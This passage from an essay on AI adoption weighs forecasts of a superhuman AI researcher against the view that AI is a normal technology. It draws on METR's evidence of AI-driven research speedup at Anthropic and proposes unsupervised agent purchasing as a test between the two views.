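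By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, by an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that benchmarks overstate usefulness and that AI spreads slowly in critical fields, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact.

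Much of the disagreement is about which tasks count. Lifland and colleagues forecast research inside an AI company, where the same organisation builds the agent, pays for it, checks it and bears the loss. Under the fourth step of the procedure, that is about the best case for fast adoption, and the hospital examples are close to the worst case. Sedasys and eye screening worked, but a more capable version of either would have been paid under the same fee schedule.

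Better models can still remove some obstacles to adoption because they make fewer errors, cope with less predictable surroundings and can check one another's work. Anthropic's reviewing program did this far better than its human testers. Better models can't decide who bears the loss from a bad purchase, though they might make insurers more willing to cover it. So task properties probably determine the order of adoption, while capability determines much of the pace in tasks where one company bears both the gains and the losses.

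In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds until a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. He doubted, though, that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's findings at Anthropic are the most direct evidence yet that recursive self-improvement may be starting, but they concern clearly defined tasks, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

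Letting agents make purchases without human approval would be a good test between the two sides, because models are improving quickly but it is still unsettled who pays for mistakes. If half of large companies allow this by the end of 2028 with no new rules or insurance, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will have failed outside the laboratories as well as inside them. If agents can do a month of a programmer's work by then and companies still have a person approve each order, a lack of capability was not what held companies back.
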